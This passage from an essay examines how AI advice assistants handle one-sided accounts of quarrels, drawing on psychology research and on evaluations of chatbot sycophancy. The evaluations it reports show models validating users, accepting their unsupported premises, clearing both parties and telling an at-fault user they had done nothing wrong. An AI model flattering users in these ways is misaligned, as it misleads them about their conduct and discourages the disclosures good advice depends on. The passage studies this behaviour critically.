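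Suppose a user writes:

> "I provoked my boyfriend again last night. He was checking my phone and I snapped at him, and then he was upset for hours. Can you help me write him an apology?"

The user has admitted only to snapping, and "provoked" may be her partner's word for it. The word "again" and the phone-checking are slight signs of abuse. They give the advisor enough reason to ask a question, but not to call the relationship abusive, since the couple may have agreed to share their phones after an affair.

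A sympathetic opening can also mislead the user. "It makes sense that you feel guilty" validates her feeling, but she may hear that she has something to feel guilty about. "That sounds like an exhausting night" is safer.

There is also a practical problem. If he checks her phone, he may read this conversation. Sex and Psychology warns that for someone experiencing abuse, even looking for help can be dangerous. The assistant should raise the matter early and keep its wording calm, which is one more reason not to call him an abuser in the first reply. It also shouldn't casually tell her to delete the chat, because a gap in the history could make him suspicious. A reply might read:

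> "That sounds like an exhausting night. Before you tell me more, could anyone else read this chat? If so, a device that only you use might be better. I wouldn't apologise for minding that he looked through your phone, because you're allowed to mind. If you said something hurtful, we can write a line about that. What usually happens when you ask him not to look?"

The reply disputes her self-blame without judging his character. It also allows that she may owe an apology for her words, though not for her objection.

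If she answers, "He grumbles, then he gives it back and we laugh about it," the assistant can help with a short apology for snapping and suggest they agree on rules about phones. If she answers, "Last time he kept it for two days, and he's blocked my sister," it should tell her that this is controlling and not her fault. It can then ask whether she feels safe tonight and offer the number of a domestic violence helpline, where someone can help her plan for staying or leaving.

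She may still want to send him something to keep the evening calm. The assistant can suggest "I'm sorry last night was so hard. Can we talk at the weekend?", which doesn't accept the blame or promise him her phone.

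## How much one side's account can show

The four views differ first on how much an assistant can learn from what a user writes. Supporters of challenge think an ordinary account often contains enough to judge who was wrong, while supporters of the no-verdict view think it rarely does.

Psychologists have studied what is missing from one party's account of a conflict. More recently, computer scientists have tested how AI models respond to such accounts.

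### What each side leaves out

For *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Sara Wotman asked people for two true stories, one about a time when somebody made them angry and one about a time when they made somebody else angry. Each person wrote both, so any difference between the two kinds of story must come from the teller's role and not their character. When people wrote as the injured party, they tended to describe the offence as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and as part of a longer history with lasting harm. When they wrote as the offender, they gave understandable reasons for what they did and described a single incident that was now over.

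The researchers suggested that some quarrels begin because those two versions differ. One person holds back their annoyance several times and finally reacts to the whole series, but the other has noticed only the last incident, so the reaction looks absurdly large. A user who noticed only the last incident could sincerely write "she's being dramatic" about a sister who is reacting to the third missed occasion in a row.

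The stories fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers heard from only one party to each quarrel. The two stories also described different events. People may simply think of a serious injury when asked how they were hurt, and a small one when asked whom they have hurt.

Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided that problem by giving everyone the same story. Participants read it while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retold it. In one of the three studies they retold it again three to five days later, and in another the researchers asked some of them to be as accurate as possible. In all three, victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both distorted it more than a control group did. They did so mostly by leaving out facts that didn't suit them.

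| Role | Tends to stress or embellish | Tends to omit or play down | A question that might bring it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who gave offence | Mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts | How serious the offence was, and their responsibility for it | "What was the evening like for her?" |
| The person who took offence | Details that show how serious the offence was | The good things the other person did | "Has he done anything since to put it right?" |

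An assistant therefore can't solve the problem by believing whoever was hurt, since victims slant the story about as much as offenders do. Asking users to be objective may not help much either, because the participants left things out even though they had no relationship to protect and nobody to blame. People in a real quarrel have more reason to slant their account, although those who want advice that works also have a reason to be frank.

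Many users have both given and taken offence in the same conflict. The user who missed the dinner gave offence by not going and is now offended by the silence, so they may say little about the dinner and focus on the three weeks since.

The length of an account is a poor guide to what it leaves out. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected two stories from each of 112 children between preschool and tenth grade, one about being hurt by another child and one about hurting somebody. Both kinds of story were equally long and detailed, but the stories about being hurt centred on the child telling them, while those about hurting someone alternated between the two sides. If adults do the same, users who feel wronged will tell an assistant the least about the other person.

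People can give a slanted account even when they aren't trying to save face. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how much of the responsibility each spouse bore for 20 activities, such as making breakfast and cleaning the house. Accurate answers from both spouses would add up to 100%, but for 16 of the activities the average total was higher. Spouses claimed too much responsibility even for causing arguments, which vanity can't easily explain. Ross and Sicoly's main explanation was that people remember their own contributions more easily than anyone else's.

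Even an honest user tends to leave out the other person's efforts. They remember each time they rang their sister, but may have forgotten some of the times she rang them, and they never saw her rearrange dinner around their shifts.

Some people also feel wronged more often than others. *Narcissists as "Victims"* (2003) reports a 14-day diary study in which people who were more narcissistic recorded more offences by others against them. From a single conversation, an assistant can't easily tell whether others often mistreat a user or the user just tends to feel mistreated.

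A user's account can also be biased in the other person's favour. *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events* cites a 1993 study in which Sandra Murray and John Holmes gave people a reason to doubt their romantic partners. The participants responded with stories that made the doubt less threatening. A user who is afraid of losing a partner may therefore explain away behaviour that would worry an outsider.

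### Human advisers who hear one side

Some therapists who see one partner alone pass judgment on the absent one. In 2022 William Doherty and Steven Harris, who study family therapy at the University of Minnesota, published a survey of 101 people who had taken a relationship problem to an individual therapist. They asked whether the therapist had suggested that the partner would never change, had a diagnosable disorder or had bad motives. They also asked whether the therapist had called the relationship doomed from the start or beyond repair, or had said that breaking up was the best option.

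In a follow-up, *Relationship Undermining in Couple Therapy*, Doherty, Harris and Mussa (2024) note that clients in the first survey often reported such statements. Clients who reported more of them also reported worse relationship outcomes and left therapy sooner.

The follow-up asked 270 people about couple therapy, where the therapist hears both partners. It used a slightly different list of statements.

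| What clients recalled the couple therapist doing | Share of clients |
|---|---|
| Proposing individual therapy instead of couple therapy | 28% |
| Telling one partner that the other had a personality problem that was harming the marriage | 14% |
| Telling the couple they were incompatible | 11% |
| Saying that the therapist could not help them | 10% |
| Suggesting that the marriage was probably beyond repair | 10% |
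| Calling divorce the best or most realistic option | 10% |

Forty per cent of clients recalled at least one of these statements. Some advisers evidently write off a relationship or blame one partner even after hearing both sides. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether hearing both sides makes such statements rarer.

Clients who recalled more kinds of undermining statements found the therapy less helpful (a correlation of −0.25) and said the relationship was in a worse state afterwards (−0.23). They were also more likely to have separated. The paper reports 38% higher odds of separation for each additional kind of statement, but its regression coefficient of 0.377 implies about 46%. At 46%, a couple with the sample's average 24% risk of separating would have a risk of about 32% if the client recalled one more kind of statement.

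None of this shows that the statements caused the break-ups. Doherty and colleagues had no recordings, and people were describing therapy that might have ended years earlier. Clients who later divorced may remember a gloomy remark better than clients who stayed married, or remember it as gloomier than it was. Therapists may also have been pessimistic because the couple was already failing. Two of the outcomes are also ambiguous, since some couples are better off apart and a short course of therapy can be successful. Even the most common statement on the list is sometimes good practice, such as when one partner is violent.

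The surveys also can't show whether the therapist or the client first raised the criticism. A therapist may have introduced a diagnosis by saying "he sounds like a narcissist," or only nodded in agreement when the client said it. Doherty and colleagues would like to use transcripts to find out how often each happens, and researchers already have transcripts for AI models.

### How AI models treat the narrator

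Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models on four forms of social sycophancy. They drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might threaten it.

| Measure | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The reply validates the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
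| Indirectness | The reply hedges or suggests, without clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | The reply accepts the user's premises without questioning them | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | The model clears both parties when each tells the story | 48% | No comparison |

The first three rows cover the 3,027 open requests for advice that the *Science* experiments also used. The validation measure in these rows covers validating the user's perspective on events as well as their feelings. It also counts harmless comfort, and the paper accepts that comfort is sometimes appropriate.

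Framing matters most for one-sided accounts, and people also handled it badly, accepting the user's premises in 60% of their answers. The models did worse on 3,777 statements that contained an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". They did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. When one user wrote of having a "psycho girlfriend", Qwen replied that the user might be experiencing "some concerning behaviors" from her. GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels, and asked what had been happening.

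For the moral measure, the researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. They then showed each model the two versions separately and allowed only two answers, "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong". In one version of a dispute, a daughter refuses to help her mother after the mother tells her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o found neither of them in the wrong, while Gemini found only the mother in the wrong.

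On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the range is more informative than the average. Some models were more than four times as likely as others to side with whoever was talking.

Cheng and colleagues treat it as sycophancy when a model clears each person in a conflict after reading that person's version, but the stories themselves may explain part of this result. Each version contains what its narrator would choose to include, and a careful person who read only the mother's version might clear her too. The models also had no way to answer that neither party was in the wrong, or that they couldn't tell.

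Another experiment in the paper helps separate the effects of flattery from those of bad evidence. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared to be a party to the quarrel. In its longer replies, GPT-4o then validated both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%, and accepted both framings in 25%, down from 74%. But in its one-word verdicts, it cleared both sides almost as often as before, in 35% of pairs compared with 40%.

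It is more likely that the slanted story misled GPT-4o than that it cleared people mainly to please them, because hiding which person was the user should then have changed its verdicts more. An assistant that didn't flatter anyone would have the same problem, and it would need the missing facts as much as a firmer tone. Telling GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives also helped, reducing the share of cases in which it accepted unsupported assumptions from 84% to about 21%. The researchers warn, however, that a user with a painful problem may not want two opposing takes on it.

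How users phrase a request might also matter. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships and sent them to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Half of the prompts left the question open ("Should I stop feeling this way?"), and half presumed the user was right ("I don't have to stop feeling this way, right?"). After the first reply, the researchers asked, "Are you sure?"

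Whether the prompt was a statement, a question or a command made no consistent difference. Whether users presumed they were right made little difference to the first reply. But human raters found that after being asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5 Mini accepted the user's framing in about 95% of replies to users who presumed they were right and 67% of replies to other users. Gemini showed no such gap on average.

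The 95% figure depends heavily on the rater. The AI judge that the researchers had selected for this measure scored the same replies at about 58% and 68%, which reverses the result, so the raters may not be measuring the same thing. The human scores for open disagreement are a little steadier. GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in about 22% of its first replies and 17% of its second, while Gemini stayed at 34%. Both models had to answer in at most 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which leaves little room to question a premise.

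An adviser also learns the facts of a conflict in a certain order. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) split 100 Reddit conflicts into instalments. After each instalment, they asked seven open models how likely it was that the forum had found the poster to be at fault. The models read the instalments as observers in one condition, and in the other they advised a simulated poster who revealed the same facts in a chat.

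In chat, the models thought the poster less likely to be at fault. This bias was strongest early, when they had mostly heard background. The poster's actions and others' reactions tended to come later, and the damaging details came especially late when the poster was at fault. The larger models corrected much of their bias as these details arrived, while the smaller ones tended to keep it. An assistant that gives its verdict after the first message may be judging before it has heard the evidence.

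By the end, chatting had made the models more accurate about posters who were not at fault and less accurate about posters who were. For most models the two effects nearly cancelled out, so an overall accuracy score would hide the bias. The models were fairly small and old by current standards, and the forum's verdict was also based on one person's story.

The researchers also varied the simulated poster's tone, adding self-blame in some versions and grievance in others, while keeping the facts the same. This didn't reliably change the models' final verdicts, nor should it have, since the facts hadn't changed. But it did change their replies. When the poster accepted blame, the models argued against warranted blame in 6% to 20% of turns, depending on the model, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. One model told an apologetic poster, whom the forum had found at fault, that they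 had done nothing wrong. A reply like that discourages the user from volunteering the details an adviser most needs.

Court cases, unlike most quarrels, leave a record of what really happened. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts rewrote 461 Chinese and American cases in two versions, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. An AI lawyer interviewed a simulated client, who knew only the first version, and then wrote a legal analysis. On average, 69% of the facts in a case were in dispute. That share would be far too high as an estimate for family quarrels, since people seldom go to court over things they agree on.

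The models often turned a client's unverified claims into analysis that favoured the client. They also asked too few of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model scored 0.58 for asking them and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.36. The models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or were reluctant to elaborate. A user who describes a conflict with a sister in two sentences and waits to be told what to think resembles both kinds of client.

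### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows that a user's complaint is weak evidence of who is at fault, while an admission can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the assistant considers three possibilities about the missed dinner: the user is mainly at fault, both are, or the sister is. Before reading anything, it assigns each a probability of one in three.

The user then writes an account that favours the user. How much the advisor can learn from it about who is at fault depends on how often users in each situation would write one. Suppose 95% would if the sister were mainly at fault, and 80% would if both were at fault. Users who are mainly at fault themselves also tend to tell the story their own way, so suppose 70% of them would write much the same account.

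Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies each starting chance by the matching percentage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Because the starting chances are equal, the user's share is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.95), or 29%.

Next, the user adds, "I'd promised to come, and I never rang." Suppose half of the users who are mainly at fault would volunteer something like this, along with 20% of those who share the blame and 5% of those whose sister is mainly at fault. The last figure is low partly because those users usually have nothing similar to confess.

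| | User mainly at fault | Both at fault | Sister mainly at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a self-favouring account | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| After the account | 29% | 33% | 39% |
| Chance of the admission | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| After the admission | 63% | 29% | 9% |

The results are rounded, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100%. The complaint, however long or bitter, raises the probability that the sister is mainly at fault only from 33% to 39%, because most users would complain whoever was at fault. A self-favouring account is only about 1.4 times as likely when the sister is mainly at fault as when the user is. The user's short admission then lowers the probability to 9%, because users are ten times as likely to make it when they are mainly at fault as when the sister is.

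The numbers are debatable, and the result depends on how often users at fault tell a self-favouring story. If only 30% did, the account alone would lower the chance that the user was mainly at fault to 15%, and the assistant could reasonably give the account more weight. The experiments on retelling suggest that slanted accounts are common, but they don't establish what percentage of users at fault give them. The calculation also assumes that, both among users who were at fault and among those who weren't, people who slant their story are as likely as others to make an admission.

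The 5% is the most doubtful figure, because it leaves out users who confess to too much. Someone whose partner blames them for everything might make such an admission 40% of the time when the partner is mainly at fault. Raising the 5% to 40% changes the final figures to 39% for the user, 18% for both and 43% for the partner, so the assistant has learned almost nothing about who was mainly at fault. An assistant that sees signs of fear or control should therefore be slower to treat a confession as evidence that the user is to blame.

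Even the original 63% is a poor basis for telling the user that the quarrel was mainly their fault, because the assistant would be wrong more than a third of the time. It can still say that breaking the promise was inconsiderate, since that is true in all three columns unless there was an emergency.

### Which details carry information

A detail is informative if the user would probably have written something different had the facts been different. Most remarks about the other person's character and motives, such as "She's being dramatic," fail that test. "All my friends agree with me" adds little, because the friends probably heard the same version. "She did it for no reason" is also weak evidence, because injured parties in Baumeister's study wrote roughly the same thing, while offenders gave reasons for what they did.

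An admission counts as evidence when it describes an act. For example, if a user says he never rang his sister, she could confirm it. "I'm a terrible brother" expresses a feeling, and the simulated posters in Samanta and colleagues' experiment could add that sort of self-blame without changing the facts. When a user says something like this, the assistant can ask what he did or didn't do before agreeing or offering reassurance.

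Quoted messages let the assistant read the other person's words and not only the user's summary of them. A user might say "She had a go at me" about a message that reads "I kept your plate warm till ten. You could have said." Users still choose what to paste, and a cruel message can look unprovoked if the one before it is missing. So the assistant should ask for the messages on either side, and for the dates if the order matters. The other person never agreed to share these messages, which is a reason to ask only for what is relevant to the question.

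The other person's stated reasons, as the user reports them, are the closest an assistant can get to hearing from that person. If a user thinks their sister is upset about a dinner, the assistant can ask, "What did she say she was upset about?" Even an unsympathetic answer, such as "She says I always do this", is useful because it shows that the sister has more than one occasion in mind, which the user's own account left out. The assistant can then ask about the other times. If the user answers, "She hasn't said", the dinner is still only a guess at the reason.

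## Whether sympathetic listening calms people or keeps anger going

Supporters of validating the user first expect sympathetic listening to calm a user who is furious with a sister. Critics expect the user to go over the offence again with someone who agrees it was awful, and to end up angrier. Psychologists have tested versions of both predictions, mostly with human listeners.

### Letting off steam

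*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants to test the common belief that anger is pressure that has to be let out, or vented. Calming activities such as meditation and muscle relaxation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who had done one would be less angry than a person who hadn't about 67% of the time. Activities that raise the heart rate, such as jogging or hitting a punchbag, made no difference on average (−0.02 standard deviations).

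This is good evidence against punching pillows. It says little about talking to a sympathetic friend, because the arousing activities were almost all physical.

The calming activities also worked less well on people whom researchers had just provoked, for instance by insulting an essay they had written. The effect in this group was only −0.22 and could be due to chance. Activities that engaged people's thoughts as well as their bodies reduced anger more (−0.73) than activities that worked on the body alone (−0.34). This gap may partly reflect other differences between the studies, but it suggests that what angry people think about affects how much they calm down.

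In 2002, Brad Bushman found more direct evidence that venting can keep anger going. He gave 600 students an insulting review of an essay they had written. Some then hit a punchbag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly. Those who thought about the person ended up angriest and behaved most aggressively. A long talk about a quarrel also keeps the user's mind on whoever hurt them, which gives critics of sympathetic listening a reason to worry.

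### Why people talk about what upset them

The psychologist Bernard Rimé studies people's habit of telling others about events that moved them, which he calls the social sharing of emotion. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) reports that people do this after 80% to 95% of emotional events, usually soon afterwards and with several listeners. Most believe that talking will make the feeling go away.

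The evidence suggests that talking about an upsetting event doesn't help people recover from it. In one study, events that people had told others about still upset them as much as events they had kept secret. In other studies, people who talked to an experimenter about an upsetting event recovered no better than people who talked about something else. But those who talked about the upsetting event found the conversation more helpful, and said that they understood the event better and felt closer to the listener.

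Rimé explains this by distinguishing relief from recovery. He argues that an event keeps upsetting someone for as long as they interpret it the same way. A user who believes their sister's silence is a punishment gets angry again each time they tell the story, because the story contains that belief. Sympathy comforts them by making them feel less alone, but it leaves the belief in place. If they learn that she was in hospital that week, they stop seeing her silence as a punishment.

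When Rimé's team asked people why they had talked to somebody about an event, most gave reasons such as comfort, support and validation, and few said they wanted a new way of seeing it. Listeners tend to comfort more and discuss less as the story becomes more intense. So after a bad quarrel, people naturally tend to have the kind of conversation that brings relief.

### Sympathetic and reframing listeners compared

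Nils and Rimé tested the explanation with 89 young adults, who watched a distressing film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with a friend, partner or sibling whom the researchers had secretly instructed. Some listeners showed sympathy, and others stayed emotionally neutral. Half of each group also reframed the film, for example by pointing out that such footage had led to tougher laws and that people also do a great deal of good. Two days later, 81 participants came back and watched the film again.

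| How the listener responded | How upset, after the talk (1–10) | How upset, two days later (1–10) | Closeness to listener, after the talk (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 |
| Sympathy and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 |
| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 |

Right after the talk, people with sympathetic listeners were more upset than people with neutral ones, but also felt closer to their listeners. Both differences had disappeared two days later, when people who had received only sympathy were about as upset as those who had received neither sympathy nor reframing. Sympathy alone therefore neither helped people recover nor did lasting harm. Reframing reduced distress on both days.

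The most useful result for an advisor is that listeners who offered both sympathy and reframing got the closeness that came with sympathy and much of the recovery that came with reframing. Reframing alone looks slightly better in the table, but with about 20 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

However, nobody in the room had been wronged by the film, and the listeners could truthfully share good news about it. An AI advisor may have no such news to share about a user's quarrel.

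An earlier experiment, led by Stephen Lepore in 2004, also used a film and found something similar. People whose listener questioned their view of the film recovered better than people who had not talked, but people whose listener validated their view did not. The listeners who raised questions disputed how bad the film was and did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so the result supports questioning a user's interpretation more than telling them they behaved badly.

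Two older experiments that Nils and Rimé also describe had different results. People who had simply talked about a film felt less stressed or more positive when they saw it again than people who hadn't talked about it. Talking may help some people find a new interpretation on their own.

Studies of people's own troubles mostly fit the pattern. In *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020), David Lee and colleagues had people discuss a bad experience in an online chat. Prompts led some to recount what had happened and how it felt, and others to look at it from a broader perspective. Those led to take the broader perspective felt less bad and had a greater sense of closure.

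*Working through lingering anger following interpersonal grievances* (2026) is the study closest to the situation of an AI advisor's users, because its participants were still angry with a real person. In a single session, 197 students either dwelt on their anger, reinterpreted the event or worked out which of their needs the other person had not met. Students who dwelt on their anger changed little, while those who reinterpreted the event were less angry and more forgiving. Among 31 patients from mental health clinics who did the same exercises in person, dwelling on the anger made it worse. The group is very small, but the result suggests that going over a grievance may do the most damage to people who are already struggling.

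Thinking hard about a quarrel isn't harmful in itself. In *When asking "why" does not hurt* (2005), the psychologist Ethan Kross and colleagues asked people to recall a time when somebody had made them angry. People who pictured the scene as an onlooker and asked themselves why they had felt that way became less upset than people who relived it and asked the same question.

### Friends who keep returning to a problem

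Those experiments lasted minutes or days. The best evidence on what happens when two people go over the same troubles for months comes from research on children's friendships. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for this. Friends who co-ruminate talk about problems often, return to the same ones, speculate about causes, dwell on bad feelings and encourage each other to continue. Among 608 pupils Rose surveyed between third and ninth grade, those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

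A single survey can't rule out that unhappy children simply have more to talk about, so in 2007 Rose and two colleagues followed 813 pupils for six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships among both girls and boys, but it predicted a later rise in depression and anxiety only among girls. Pupils with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more.

These studies measured mood, not anger, and the pupils were talking to friends who had problems of their own. Still, the studies show how a habit can make people unhappier while giving them good reason to keep it up. A girl who judged those conversations by how close she felt to her friend would conclude that they were helping.

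### Whether sympathy has to come first

If most of the benefit comes from reframing, an advisor could skip the sympathy and start there, but Nils and Rimé advise against this. They argue that people who have just been hurt want comfort and hold on to their first interpretation, and become more open to another one later. Because this argument is about the time since the event, it might justify offering sympathy tonight and a new interpretation next week, but it doesn't directly support putting a kind sentence before a critical one in the same reply.

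One experiment suggests that an advisor shouldn't delay offering a new interpretation. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, participants wrote about a bad experience and received a reply. Replies that reframed the experience helped most when people had just expressed their deepest emotions. People who had already reinterpreted the event in their own writing gained nothing from any reply. Expressing feelings may therefore prepare people for a new interpretation, even if the reply contains no sympathy.

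The best test of adding validation to reframing is an experiment by Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent incident at work that had angered them and discuss it with GPT-4o for at least five rounds. In every group, the chatbot tried to help participants see the incident differently. In half of the groups, it also named their emotion in each reply, called it legitimate and claimed to share it.

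Anger fell by 1.18 points on a seven-point scale with validation and by 0.92 without it. Among participants who believed the chatbot was a human expert, it fell by 1.49 points with validation and 1.24 without. Validation therefore added about a quarter of a point to the drop in both comparisons, which is modest compared with the total.

The experiment had no group that received validation without reframing, and it measured anger only immediately afterwards. The chatbot validated in every reply, so the results also can't show that validation has to come first. Some replies included claims such as feeling "a bit hurt as well". An honest assistant would probably leave these out, which might reduce the benefit.

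Calmer people aren't necessarily more willing to make amends. In the experiments by Cheng's team, a warmer tone had no detectable effect on whether people who read a criticism wanted to apologise.

Reframing can fail if it comes before the advisor understands the problem. One participant in *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of AI-written reframes, received the line "I can find ways to stay connected and supported". His main difficulty was outside his control, and he dismissed the line as "empty talk". An opening that shows the advisor understands the situation may therefore help by itself. Whether it must also be sympathetic has not been tested.

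### What chatbot trials have measured

The strongest evidence for venting to a chatbot comes from a Singapore study, *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which asked young adults to recall a frustrating experience with another person. In one session they talked about it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and in another they wrote about it in a document. According to Singapore Management University, anger, fear and frustration fell more with the chatbot, while sadness and stress did not differ reliably.

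This counts against the idea that sympathetic replies quickly inflame people. But the researchers measured feelings right after each session, when Rimé would also expect relief. They let My AI reply in its own way, so it may have offered new interpretations as well as comfort.

*Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 279 people vented and received replies written by AI. Their stress and loneliness fell afterward, by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Every participant vented, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from venting.

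In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup either to one session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit or to surveys alone. The chatbot first asked what had happened, then looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", examined the evidence for it and suggested other explanations. The researchers gave the model separate instructions for each stage because models told to validate and challenge at the same time tend to revert to validating.

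After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group, a large difference. After about five weeks, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3. The gap narrowed mainly because the survey group kept improving, so the session may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A third of the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up. The trial also can't show that the reframing was responsible, because no group received only sympathy.

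Rumination has received less attention. In *Moodie* (2026), a study of roughly 20 people who were anxious about missing out on social events, participants said they ruminated less after a week with either of two chatbots. The study had no group without a chatbot, and anxiety about missing out is a different problem from anger at another person.

None of these trials reports whether users later spoke to the person they had been upset with. The nearest evidence is a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier at the end and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

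### Calmer is not the same as fairer

An interpretation can calm someone even if it isn't true. Li and Shih's instructions to the chatbot included a model answer for a person who thinks a classmate is sneering at them. In it, the chatbot first suggests that the sneer might be a coincidence, then adds that otherwise the people sneering "are unkind people" who don't deserve attention. The second part might well soothe the user, but the chatbot would be judging people it has never heard from.

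Telling the user who missed the birthday dinner that "her silence says more about her than about you" would work in the same way. This new interpretation may reduce the anger, but it also removes the reason to ring the sister. An advisor should therefore offer only interpretations that fit what the user has reported, and present them as possibilities.

Some anger is also worth keeping. Li and Shih cite research in which angry people were more willing to confront unfair treatment. If a partner keeps taking a user's phone, a reply that attributes this to the partner's worry might calm the user and help the partner control them.

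### A user who comes back every night

Rimé's account predicts that if the assistant only sympathises with the user with the silent sister, the relief will fade within hours, and the anger and the wish to talk will return. The user might then tell the same story every evening for a week. The user may still rate every conversation highly, and the developer may count the visits as a success.

A friend who had heard the story five times would probably lose patience, or at least ask what the user was going to do about it. A chatbot will keep listening unless its developers build in a limit. An assistant with no record of earlier chats can't see that the user has told the story before, but words like "still" and "again" are a hint, and it can ask.

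It should also ask whether anything new has happened, because people return to a quarrel for different reasons. If the sister has sent a cruel message since yesterday, the user has a fresh injury and needs a fresh hearing. If a partner has made another threat, the assistant should turn to the user's safety. If nothing has changed, another full round of sympathy will probably bring another evening's relief and little else. A better reply might be:

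> "You still haven't heard from her, and it still hurts. We've been over that dinner a few times, and I don't think I've helped you get any further. Has anything happened since yesterday? If not, I'd like to try something different. You've been reading her silence as a punishment. What would you expect to see if she were hurt and waiting for you to ring?"

Only one sentence of the reply is sympathy. The rest addresses the belief that has kept the anger going, without claiming that it is false. The user may answer, "She'd have told Mum she was upset, and she did", which is new information and gives the user a reason to ring.

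Some users will say they only want to vent tonight. That is their decision, and the studies give no reason to think that one more evening of venting does lasting harm. The assistant can listen and acknowledge the hurt without adding accusations, then ask whether they'd like to work on a message to the sister tomorrow.

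## What makes people apologise, and whether affirmation helps

If the user owes the sister an apology, a message to her will probably need to include it. Supporters of validation expect users to admit fault once they feel accepted, while supporters of challenge expect them to admit it once someone points it out. Both assume that an apology is worth having, and the evidence mostly supports this.

### What an apology achieves

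*The Road to Forgiveness* (Fehr, Gelfand and Nag, 2010) pooled 175 studies with 26,006 participants to find what predicts forgiveness. Receiving an apology was one of the better predictors, with a correlation of roughly 0.4, well above the 0.28 correlation between therapeutic alliance and recovery. Part of this link may arise because people apologise more readily for small offences, or to someone who is likely to forgive them anyway. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives an apology. Szanton et al. (2025) note that the benefits of apologies appear in bodily measures and in how people share resources, as well as in what people say about the offender.

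Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, tested which parts of an apology matter most. They divided apologies into six parts: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, a promise not to do it again, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. Participants rated these parts singly and in combination, some after reading about an accountant who had filed an incorrect tax return. Apologies with more parts got higher ratings. Admitting responsibility mattered most, offering repair came second, and asking for forgiveness mattered least.

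Apologies also worked better when the accountant hadn't known the tax rules than when the accountant had broken them knowingly. By the same logic, a user who lost track of time at work has an easier apology to make than one who claimed to be working and went for drinks. The second user's sister has just learned that the user lied to her, so she has reason to doubt the apology too.

People may want different things from an apology. The Psychologist describes a study in which Fehr and Gelfand had 175 students rate three kinds of apology: one that offered compensation, one that expressed empathy and one that acknowledged a broken rule. The best kind depended on how the recipients saw themselves. If a user wants to apologise to a sister, an assistant can ask what she has complained about before. If it was always "you never think about me", an expensive present may not address her complaint.

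### When apologies fail

An apology can contain every part on the list and still go wrong if the user defends themselves in it. The psychologist Karina Schumann told Pittwire that a strong apology doesn't justify the behaviour or blame the person who was hurt. This makes the explanation the riskiest part. "I was finishing a report" is an explanation, but adding "so there was nothing I could do" makes it an excuse, because the user is now using the report to avoid responsibility.

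Being pressured into an apology may spoil it less than one would expect. In 2007 experiments by Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich, people who received a coerced apology accepted it almost as readily as a spontaneous one, while onlookers were much less impressed by it. The sister might therefore accept an apology that a chatbot talked the user into. But a user who doesn't believe they did anything wrong has little reason to behave differently at the next birthday.

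An apology can also come too early. In 2005 Cynthia Frantz and Courtney Bennigson found that people were more satisfied with an apology that came later in the conversation, after they'd had a chance to say how they felt. So it may help if the user begins by asking the sister what the evening was like for her.

### Why people hold back

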